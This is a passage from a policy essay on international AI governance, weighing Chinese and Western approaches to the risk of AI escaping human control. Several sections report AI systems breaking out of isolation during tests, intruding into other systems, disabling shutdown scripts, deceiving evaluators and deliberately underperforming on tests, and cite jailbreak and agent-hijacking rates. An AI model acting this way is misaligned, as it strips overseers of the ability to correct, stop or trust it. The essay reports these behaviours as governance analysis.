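The voting rules protect sovereignty less than the rhetoric suggests. The governing Council decides by consensus where it can, but if every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision. Two-thirds of all members make a quorum. If all 38 countries ratified, 26 would be enough for a meeting, and 18 votes, less than half the membership, could settle a question for everybody. Magliveras thinks the organisation might even produce legally binding principles without a further treaty. A member that disliked the result could leave, but only after at least a year's notice.

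Sovereignty-first states have therefore accepted, in principle, an international body that could outvote them on AI. This weakens any claim that they object to shared rules as such. But they may expect this body to require little of them, and the promise about "unnecessary" constraints encourages that expectation. Neither the United States nor the EU belongs to WAICO, and Magliveras doubts that the EU would ever be interested, since it has its own AI law. He also calls WAICO "devised and so far executed by one state", so a government that distrusts rules written in Washington could also distrust rules written in Shanghai.

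### Conditions for cooperation

Chinese writers often attach conditions to safety cooperation, but few reject it outright. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University asks for three things: reciprocity, meaning that the United States accepts the duties it asks of China; a bounded scope, so that an agreement about a few dangers doesn't grow into supervision of a country's whole AI industry; and openness, which would give other states a place in the process.

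These are reasonable terms, and the mutual duty to isolate dangerous systems and report escapes would satisfy the first two fairly well. Openness is harder to combine with the other two. Two governments can agree on a short list of dangers more easily than 40 can, and each additional participant will want to add its own subjects. As a compromise, China and the United States could settle the technical core and then let any state join on the same terms, though latecomers would again be signing rules that others wrote.

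The account affiliated with China's state broadcaster called for proof of equal rules for American companies before substantive talks began. Equal treatment is a reasonable term for an agreement, but requiring it before talks gives Beijing a way to put them off indefinitely, because American federal law on AI safety is thin and Chinese diplomats cannot change it. The requirement also reverses the usual order of negotiation, in which governments offer changes to their own law in exchange for changes elsewhere.

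### Why many developing states put access first

Most governments are more familiar with the danger of missing out on AI than with the danger of losing control of it. In August 2025, when the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the Assembly's main bloc of developing countries. Its representative said that AI could transform public services, education and health, but only if countries had fair access and the gap between them did not widen (Pan 2025, reporting for Xinhua). Iraq named sovereignty, fairness and transparency as the principles to follow. Denmark, speaking for the EU, also welcomed the new bodies as a way to help developing countries build capacity, so rights-first states do not dispute this priority.

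Representation is a separate grievance. Economic Daily's *Action Is What Matters in Global AI Governance* (2026), a Chinese newspaper commentary, says that developing countries are seriously under-represented. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres made much the same point in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Minette Libom Li Likeng of Cameroon said, according to Fudan University's summary of her remarks, that because AI's security challenges cross borders, all countries must take part in governing it and none should be left at the margins.

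China has understood what these governments want. Capacity building is the first of WAICO's announced priorities, and Xi's offers in July included 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning tool for 30 countries. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", but a government can accept the training without believing that China is generous. Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, is mainly for allies and partners, including Japan, Britain and India, so countries outside it have fewer alternatives to China's offers.

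The preference is also practical, because a country with no frontier AI companies has nothing to regulate under a rule about frontier developers, and its officials have limited time. A flood warning saves lives this year. Protection from an escaped AI system is very valuable if the danger is real, but a health or finance minister cannot easily judge whether it is.

### How far the replies succeed

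Supporters of a common agenda reply first that governments can negotiate export controls and safety rules separately. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to communist countries through a committee known as CoCom, yet Washington and Moscow signed several treaties limiting nuclear weapons during those years. The Zhongjiao institute criticizes American policy but thinks the United States and China could still cooperate on extremely high-risk AI, such as models that help people make biological weapons. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI while the chip restrictions remained.

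This shows that a safety agreement need not wait for a settlement on chips, but it does not remove the suspicion that the agreement will serve export controls. American officials could learn little from Soviet missile counts about which computers to withhold, whereas they would learn from a report on a dangerous Chinese model how capable it was and perhaps which chips its developer used. The parties could promise to keep safety information away from officials who write export controls. Nobody outside the receiving government could readily check that promise, so the first reports would have to contain little beyond a warning and the technical details needed to stop the system.

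The second reply, a narrow list of dangers, deals better with the complaint about overstretched security. If an agreement covers only systems that break out of isolation, copy themselves without permission or resist shutdown, no government can easily use it against a translation service or a medical model. The list would have to describe behaviour, because a threshold based on computing power would catch every ambitious newcomer, dangerous or not. The American use of 10^26 operations shows how readily officials can reuse such a threshold for another purpose.

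But a narrow rule can still be unequal. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty deals with a single danger, yet it recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a device before 1967. India has always refused to join because it considers the treaty discriminatory. An AI agreement could be unequal in the same way if the leading companies' existing models were exempt from tests that later competitors had to pass. Applying the same tests to old and new models would avoid this. States would still have to settle who designs the tests, however short the list of rules.

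The third reply, addressed directly to developing states, is that those with the least capacity may be the least able to contain an escaped system. This is probably right. A ministry that has a handful of security specialists and rents its computing from a foreign company would be unlikely to notice an intrusion that the victims in the Anthropic case had missed, and it might not have the authority to shut down the servers involved. Such a country gains more from prevention abroad than a rich country does, because it has less capacity to respond at home.

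This is a persuasive answer to the idea that loss of control is a rich country's worry. It does not show that rich countries won't abuse safety rules, and it strengthens the demand for capacity, since a country needs trained people and its own computing to detect an intrusion. Including incident response in capacity programmes would therefore resolve part of the dispute over priorities, and WAICO could teach it as easily as any other subject.

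Access and safety do conflict in the case of open-weight models. Chinese open models are often more affordable than American ones, as Ng and Chan observe, which makes them attractive across the developing world. Once people have downloaded such a model, its developer cannot recall it. If a future model proved capable of escaping control, the obvious precaution would be to withhold its weights, but this would seriously disadvantage countries that cannot afford the alternatives. None of the three replies solves this problem. An agreement could compensate those countries with cheap access to the same model on supervised servers, but they would then depend on a foreign company or government that could cut them off, which sovereignty-first states set out to avoid.

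## The rights-first objection to a shared agenda

Rights-first governments have their own reason to fear loss of control. Under their laws, a person harmed by a decision should be able to find out who made it, challenge it and perhaps get it reversed. Human oversight of an AI system means that somebody can answer to the people its decisions affect. If the system has escaped human control, a court can still order it to stop, but nobody can carry out the order.

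The same reasoning makes these governments wary of a joint agenda with sovereignty-first states. An official may control an AI system completely and answer to nobody outside the government. If an agreement requires only that humans be in control, a system that censors a whole population could easily meet its terms.

### Oversight and accountability in European rules

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a treaty on AI and human rights, requires governments that join to ensure both oversight of AI systems and accountability for the harm these systems do to human rights. Governments must also let affected people complain to an authority and give them enough information to contest a decision. In the treaty's explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) adds that those responsible must be "answerable" and that it should be possible to trace a decision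 to a specific person or organisation.

Several provisions would help against loss of control, although the treaty never uses the phrase. Governments must require testing, where appropriate, before an AI system's first use. They also agree to exchange information about risks, including those found in research, and the treaty encourages them to involve countries that have not joined. China could therefore take part in these exchanges without signing anything about rights.

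The treaty has large exemptions. A government need not apply it to AI that protects its national security, though that work must still comply with international law, and the treaty does not cover national defence at all. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. The research exemption matters because the escapes of July 2026 happened during tests. The treaty would apply to an unreleased model only if a break-in at another company could interfere with human rights, as the theft of private data arguably does.

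SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who called the treaty's obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats". According to EU Monitor, the EU's main AI law, the AI Act, also excludes systems that governments use exclusively for national security. This exclusion weakens the rights-first side in any negotiation, because Chinese diplomats can reply that European governments exempt their own security services from the rules.

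The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It had 21 signatories in June (Council of Europe, 2026), but in October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member, as having ratified it.

The EU deals with loss of control much more directly. The AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Independent experts drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks,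 harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The code defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is broader than the definition in the 2026 international safety report, which covers only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Before release, a company must decide whether the risk is acceptable and usually has to let outside evaluators test the model. The drafters considered 20 working days an appropriate length for most of these tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

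The code's entry on loss of control does not mention rights, and a Chinese regulator could adopt it almost word for word. Rights appear elsewhere in the code, which requires companies looking for risks beyond the compulsory four to consider dangers to free expression, privacy and democratic processes, as well as the concentration of power. Europe's rules therefore show that a government can describe loss of control separately without giving up its other concerns.

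### The fear of legitimising repression

The objection to a shared agenda is mainly about what would come with such a definition. A government that negotiates with China over runaway AI treats Chinese officials as partners in AI safety. Beijing could present the agreement as approval of its whole system of AI control. The agreement might also give states new powers over companies, researchers and users, which some states would use against critics.

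In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Yaqiu Wang (2026) makes a broader version of this case, arguing that China is exporting political control through both its models and its proposals for global rules. Chinese models accounted for more than half of the tokens (units of text) that AI models processed worldwide in February 2026. Many are cheap open-weight models, and developers abroad who adapt them may leave their political restrictions intact. China's 2025 action plan on AI governance includes a promise to protect privacy but omits free expression and access to information. Wang expects wider adoption of this framework to weaken the rights that AI affects most.

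Wang also points to a gap between Chinese rhetoric and conduct. Chinese diplomats have signed statements supporting linguistic and cultural diversity, while the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that China was using language models in minority languages to deepen surveillance of ethnic minorities. The surveillance is the most troubling part of the evidence because a system used this way could be under perfect human control.

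Other parts of Wang's argument are weaker. Wang faults China for not signing the Council of Europe's convention, but China was not among the non-European states that helped negotiate it. China also refused to endorse a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in early 2026, but so did the United States. More importantly, Wang does not discuss AI escaping human control. The argument counts against a loss-of-control agreement only if that agreement adopts China's wider programme or improves China's standing.

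Some evidence suggests that Chinese officials expect their reputation to improve. Alex Colville, in *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, an article for the China Media Project, quotes an expert commentary on an official Chinese safety framework. The commentary said the framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. That motive is not necessarily bad, since a government that wants a reputation for safety may have to earn it. It becomes a problem if foreign governments accept that reputation without checking what "safety" covers.

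### Political content and safety in the same Chinese rules

Chinese regulation of generative AI combines political controls on content with protections for users. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 first requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also requires them to prevent discrimination, respect privacy and make their output more accurate. A European regulator would recognize most of these last three requirements.

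Article 17 requires a security assessment for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The requirement therefore depends on a service's possible influence on the public, whatever its technical capabilities. Under Article 14, a company that discovers a user doing something illegal must keep the records and report to the authorities. Because Chinese law prohibits some political speech, companies can be required to report dissidents as well as fraudsters.

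*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a supporting document from the Chinese standards body National Technical Committee 260, sets out how companies should carry out the assessment. It calls for attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, all routes to loss of control. But its list of 31 safety risks for testing includes none of these. Eight of the 31 fall under the heading of violations of socialist core values, which also covers terrorism and violent content.

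A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that the company has marked as off limits, and no more than 5% of a second sample. The second sample includes acceptable questions about China's political system, so the committee expected models to answer some questions about politics. Companies must also screen what users type and take measures such as suspending the service when a user enters prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day.

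A model could meet all of these targets without anybody checking whether it can copy itself to another computer. Later Chinese frameworks cover loss of control more fully, but the 2024 document still gives foreign negotiators reason to be cautious. If an agreement simply recognised each country's own "safety assessment", Europe would accept a test of political content as evidence that a model was under control.

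### Political restrictions in exported models

Several research groups have tested whether Chinese models carry these political limits abroad. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political requests, set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They were also more reluctant to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. This pattern resembles earlier findings on Chinese internet censorship, and caution alone would not explain it.

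Liu and colleagues do not claim that Chinese regulation caused the refusals, since training data and company choices also differ between countries. But they found the gap even among open-weight models, so people who download these models may get the restrictions too.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, published in February 2026, reports that all six Chinese models failed a ten-item test on Taiwan's sovereignty. MiniMax M2 did best, with five out of ten in Chinese and six in English, while Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both languages. The test is short, and because Taiwan's status is the subject on which Beijing is least flexible, the results probably overstate how restricted the models are in general.

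Other tests found much less censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B on the 10,030 prompts it had used to study censorship in DeepSeek R1, and QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13. That count would miss answers that repeated the official line. NIST, the US government's standards agency, looked for such answers in Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and NIST found minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. NIST's low figures for languages other than Chinese are more convincing because the agency works for China's main competitor.

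Uganda's Sunflower model, which Wang cites, is a more complicated case. A Ugandan non-profit built it with the government on top of Alibaba's Qwen-3. Colville's organisation put each political question to the model three times, in Luganda. The model gave balanced answers about Taiwanese history but described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics. It also attributed the high salaries of Ugandan members of parliament to their hard work. Alibaba's own Qwen models freely mention the public controversy over this pay, so the answer about salaries probably came from the local adaptation. A government can evidently add its own political slant to an open model, or benefit from such a slant, without help from the Chinese government.

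A regulator's success in making models avoid subjects such as Tiananmen Square also gives outsiders little evidence that it can make them technically safe or keep them under control. In a separate evaluation, NIST found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around its restrictions, compared with 8% for American models. AI agents running on that model were also 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better.

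### Cold War precedents

Supporters of cooperation reply that states can reach an agreement about one danger without endorsing anything else their partners do. In *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), an interview by the Stockholm think tank ISDP, the French researcher Tom Abram argues that Europe should work with China on AI as it has on climate change. He accepts that the two sides disagree about individual rights.

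But Abram's proposals go beyond one danger. They include learning from China's registry of algorithms, which Abram also describes as a way for the authorities to keep some control over what companies develop. The reply is more persuasive for a narrower agreement.

American dealings with the Soviet Union partly support the reply. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive nuclear missiles. Neither text mentioned human rights, yet American pressure over them grew. The Jackson-Vanik amendment, which became law in January 1975, withheld normal trade terms from communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet government abandoned a trade agreement in protest but kept to the arms agreements. On a visit to Moscow in 1988, Ronald Reagan met dissidents and, with Mikhail Gorbachev, brought a treaty on intermediate-range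 missiles into force.

The Soviet Union did obtain some endorsement in 1972, but it came from a separate statement of basic principles that the two leaders signed at the same summit. The statement based the two countries' relations on "sovereignty, equality, non-interference in internal affairs and mutual advantage", and Soviet leaders valued this recognition highly. Governments that want to avoid legitimising a partner should therefore pay as much attention to any accompanying declaration as to the technical agreement.

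AI is also harder to isolate as a subject than missiles. Interceptor missiles can't be used for censorship, but people write, search for information and organise with the same AI models that might one day escape control, so rules about those models can easily affect speech.

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which was not legally binding, put rights and non-intervention in one text. Thirty-five states signed it, including the United States, the Soviet Union and almost all of Europe. Principle VI rules out intervention in another state's internal affairs, and Principle VII commits the signatories to respect human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The states also agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days in advance.

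Many Western critics thought at the time that Moscow had won, because the Helsinki Final Act declared Europe's post-war frontiers inviolable. Soviet officials then used Principle VI, on non-intervention, to dismiss complaints under Principle VII, on human rights. But the signatories had promised to publish the text, and in 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to record violations. A Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. The Final Act did not protect him, but he and foreign governments could use it to quote Brezhnev's own commitments. In 1991 the participating states, still including the Soviet Union, agreed that human rights commitments were not exclusively an internal affair.

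Helsinki shows that sovereignty-first and rights-first states can sign a single text without settling which principle prevails. But Moscow accepted Principle VII because it badly wanted recognition of the frontiers, and rights-first states have nothing comparable to offer China on AI. Beijing can also take its proposals to WAICO. For an urgent agreement on loss of control, it is more realistic to follow the 1972 approach and sign a technical text that leaves rights out, while governments pursue them elsewhere.

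### Which safety measures threaten rights

The harm from that omission depends mainly on what the agreement asks governments to do. Requiring every user of AI to prove their identity would be among the most dangerous measures. People ask chatbots about their health, religion and politics, and a government that could attach a name to each question could easily find its critics. The benefit would be small, because ordinary users do not cause a system to escape its developer's control. A better rule would require proof of identity only from customers who rent enough computing power to train or run a frontier model at scale, most of whom would be companies.

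Monitoring needs a similar distinction. Developers have to watch their AI systems, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the July intrusion. They need to know whether an agent has opened a forbidden network connection or copied itself, which does not require a list of banned political words. But an agent's records also reveal what its user was doing. If the agent was helping a journalist, the records might identify a source. An agreement could let developers keep these records, require them to remove personal details from any report, and bar the authorities from using the reports to prosecute speech. The last rule would be hard to enforce in a country without independent courts.

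Testing models before release threatens rights much less, because the tests examine a machine. Evaluators don't need to collect anything about the public to check whether a model tries to break out of isolation or resist shutdown. The danger is that governments could add other tests to the shared list. If they added one for content "harmful to social stability", foreign evaluators would be helping to improve censorship. The parties should therefore agree on a closed list of behaviours to test, and each government would have to run any political tests separately and under its own name.

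Incident notices between governments are safer still, because they rarely need to identify a private person. A government could still abuse them by reporting an uncensored foreign chatbot as "out of control". To prevent that, the duty to notify should apply only when a system has acted against its operator's instructions or escaped the operator's control, regardless of what it has said.

However, notices depend on one kind of freedom, because somebody inside a company or ministry must be willing to report bad news. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Soviet authorities said nothing publicly for more than two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. The experts who drafted the EU's code asked the Commission for a protected, anonymous channel for AI whistleblowers. A duty to give similar protection to people who report an escape would serve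 both safety and rights, and a sovereignty-first government could carry it out under its own law.

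## What loss of control means in Chinese policy and research

Chinese standards officials now describe AI systems that deceive their testers, refuse to shut down and break into other people's computers, which is very close to what foreign safety researchers worry about. But Chinese texts also use the language of control when discussing banned speech, foreign suppliers and the spread of weapons knowledge, so two governments could sign the same sentence about keeping AI under control while committing to different things.

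### Three Chinese terms

*Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a translator has to pick one. China's main guidance document on AI risk is called the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in English, while the committee that wrote it has "Cybersecurity" in its English name, and the Chinese names of both contain 安全. Translators can also disagree about a single sentence. In July 2026 Xi Jinping asked how to guarantee 安全 when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English text, Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026), has "security". The newsletter Sinocism chose "safety" in its own version, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Xi's Chinese audience heard a word that covers both, but an English reader may take "security" to be about spies and hackers and "safety" to be about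 malfunctions.

*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", has an even looser meaning. It can refer to safety, political control or independence from foreign suppliers, and it can even describe a public mood. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Matt Sheehan quotes a headline from China's *Science and Technology Daily*: "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable." The "technological anxiety" was people's fear that AI would leave them behind.

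*Shikong* (失控) is the usual Chinese term for loss of control. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) tried to define it in a glossary project that grew out of an unofficial dialogue with American experts. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term as applied to AI. Writers generally treat it as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on how they define control. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the entry (not the Chinese premier of the same name), therefore proposed defining an AI system as out of control if it fails to operate according to the objectives humans intended, or if humans cannot effectively oversee its operation and intervene.

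The second alternative is close to the international definition, although it does not require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The first is much wider. It covers a translation program that garbles a contract and so fails to meet its users' objectives, even though they can close the program. The international definition leaves out such failures.

Li also suggests borrowing two tests from international law that courts have used to decide whether a state controls an armed group. Under "overall control", the state finances or equips the group and also helps organise or plan its military actions. The International Court of Justice applied a stricter test, "effective control", to the contras in its Nicaragua judgment. In Li's summary, this test requires that the state directly ordered the acts in question. The analogy does not work very well for AI. Nobody orders each step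 that an AI agent takes, so almost no agent would count as controlled under the stricter test, while a developer might meet the looser one even as its agent did something forbidden. As Li describes them, both tests also leave out whether the controller could have made the group stop, which is the main concern with AI.

The definition is one scholar's proposal, not government policy. It still shows that a Chinese specialist who looked for an agreed meaning at the end of 2025 could not find one.

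### From one scenario to a list of observed behaviour

National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the standards body behind the 2024 testing requirements, has published a version of the AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. It works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. None of the three versions is legally binding.

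TC260 wrote version 1.0 of the framework to implement China's 2023 diplomatic initiative on AI governance, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). Loss of control was a small part of that version. It covered autonomous behaviour that could rival human control, as ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) notes, but TC260 had not yet made preventing loss of control a governance principle.

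TC260 described a loss-of-control scenario in version 2.0 of its framework, published on 15 September 2025. In this scenario, AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, with the risk of "vying with humanity for control" (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). A new appendix on trustworthy AI put human control first, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. TC260 also recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations and wanted developers to test regularly whether a model might escape control.

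The mention of self-awareness differs from the international definition, which does not require an AI system to be conscious. A program with no inner life could still copy itself and resist deletion. But the Chinese drafters may have meant something less than consciousness. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, by Logogram, examines a 2021 paper on advanced AI by Huang Tiejun of Peking University and six co-authors, who used "consciousness" partly for what English-speaking researchers would call situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) or scheming against its overseers. If TC260 used the word in the same way, most of the difference disappears.

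TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, no longer relies on self-awareness to explain the danger. It says that a model trying to finish a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse its users' instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script and of others that deliberately did badly once they recognised a test. It also describes models that broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and intruded into real systems. That description closely matches OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, although TC260 doesn't name either company.

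TC260 goes further in the preface, observing that AI shows "a self-accelerating trend" of models improving themselves and calling for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction might exceed human control. This description of the problem would fit in the international safety report.

It is harder to tell how much priority Chinese officials give the problem. The same document calls innovation the first priority of AI governance, and it lists deception and shutdown refusal among many other risks, including false answers, biased data and unreliable chips. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said that version 3.0 was not mandatory but that regulators might use it as a benchmark. Testing is also less developed than the written framework. Wang Zhiwei, of the internet regulator's data and technology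 centre, said that China urgently needed routine professional testing of models' safety guardrails, according to China National Radio's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses on These Areas* (2026).

### Xi's speech of July 2026

Chinese officials had talked about runaway AI for some years before Xi did so in public. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, was looking for encouraging remarks, so its collection doesn't show how often Chinese figures make them.

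Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 carried much more authority. He began the passage on risk by calling for AI that is "secure and controllable" and "a trusted tool for humanity". He then asked countries to take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. Near the end he promised to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", but he did not define "loss of control".

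Chinese guidance already used "inherent and secondary" as a technical distinction, though the phrase sounds vague in English. TC260 defines inherent risks as those that come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Secondary risks, which TC260 also translates as "derivative", are the wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. TC260 places risks from how people use AI between the two, and Xi covered those by mentioning abuse and malicious use. The speech therefore follows TC260's whole classification quite closely, and covers loss of control along with nearly every other risk from AI.

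Directly after the sentence on human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. The Chinese word for "security" here is again 安全, so Xi used the same word for what AI needs and for what some governments take too far. Negotiators could cite the first sentence to support a proposal to contain dangerous models, but if the proposal also restricted who could buy chips or use models, Beijing could cite the second against it. Chinese officials have since reacted in this way. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing dismissed some foreign warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back.

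Specialists who discussed the speech for DigiChina disagreed about the concerns behind it. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies thought that "inherent" risks might hint at concern over flaws in how developers design models, but was not convinced that China's leaders were worried about alignment. Arcesati based this view partly on an essay published in the party's leading theory journal the day before the speech, arguing that if the essay represents the party's thinking, the party is leaning towards a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power as AI spreads.

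Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, concluded that AI regulation had risen substantially on the government's agenda. Schaefer predicted that Chinese companies would face more testing of their models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what they may release. Because Xi had reaffirmed support for open-source AI, Schaefer did not expect China to give it up yet.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, attributed the speech to China's technical progress. Lu said that decision makers had treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, a government that wants to lead the world on AI has to engage with other countries' fears. Lu left open whether the change was sincere. Lu's account explains the timing of the speech well, but not why TC260 had included the danger in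 2024, when Chinese models were further behind.

Version 3.0 of the framework came out two months later. TC260 presented it partly as a search for answers to the questions Xi had asked in Shanghai, and turned his sentence on monitoring, early warning and human control into one of its principles almost word for word, so the speech did influence the bureaucracy. The new list of deceptive and disobedient behaviour also shows that officials working under the internet regulator understand misalignment, whatever Xi had in mind. Schaefer's prediction of stricter rules has only partly come true, because the framework does not bind companies.

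None of the readings settles whose control Xi wants to protect. Sheehan and Singer describe the party's fear as AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". The distinction between human control and party control makes no practical difference for a system that evades everyone, but it matters when deciding whether a model that criticises the party is under control.

### What scientists and policy experts say

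Some of China's best-known computer scientists describe the danger in stronger terms than their government does. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction, and said in April 2026 that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. MIRI documents these views, which concern loss of control in the full sense used internationally.

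Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, uses the term differently, in the broad sense given in the first half of the CISS definition. In a 2022 speech, Zhang said that researchers had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". Zhang was talking about neural networks that people can't fully explain or rely on, and was more concerned about deepfakes and fraud than about machines seizing power.

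Logogram, which summarises Zhang's speech, notes that prominent Chinese scientists rarely contradict party policy in public, and that some may talk about AI safety mainly to look farsighted. But they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not yet taken a position. Many of the remarks come from speeches given in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they are probably not meant to reassure foreigners.

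A scientist's concern does not always affect what their institution does. Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Huang chairs, has not produced much safety research. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, has committed more resources to safety. Zhou argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and the laboratory has one of China's largest and best groups of safety researchers.

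The people who advise on policy seem to have other priorities. Early in 2024 and again early in 2026, Sheehan asked about a dozen influential members of China's AI policy community to rank a list of risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. They ranked the effect on jobs sixth out of seven in 2024 but second in 2026, just behind misinformation and far ahead of everything else. Sheehan does not give the rank of catastrophic risk, which was also on the list, but it must have finished well behind the top two in 2026.

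Sheehan calls the surveys "very unscientific". The sample of a dozen people was tiny and not random, and some participants may not have ranked the risks by their real beliefs. "Catastrophic risk" also includes misuse, such as helping terrorists make weapons, so the answers do not measure concern about loss of control alone. The second survey took place before the break-ins of July 2026. Even so, the result fits the official documents, in which unemployment and harmful content are practical problems and AI escaping human control is one possible future danger among many.

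### Safety practice inside China

Chinese policymakers began preparing for AI that escapes human control before warnings from Anthropic researchers drew attention in China, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The work that deals most directly with loss of control is voluntary, while the binding rules deal mostly with other matters.

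In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The framework sets "yellow lines", which give early warning, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk, for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. The laboratory hopes that companies will adopt the framework, but adoption is voluntary.

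The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but it does no testing of its own. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represents the country in international discussions. It is a network of existing bodies, and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the English name. Several members, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models. Some of these tests check for dangerous chemical advice and others for answers that harm China's national image. Singer and colleagues could not always establish how good the tests were.

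In February 2025, China's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters that need monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The listing is weak evidence of concern about loss of control in particular, because an AI "security incident" could just as well be a hacked chatbot.

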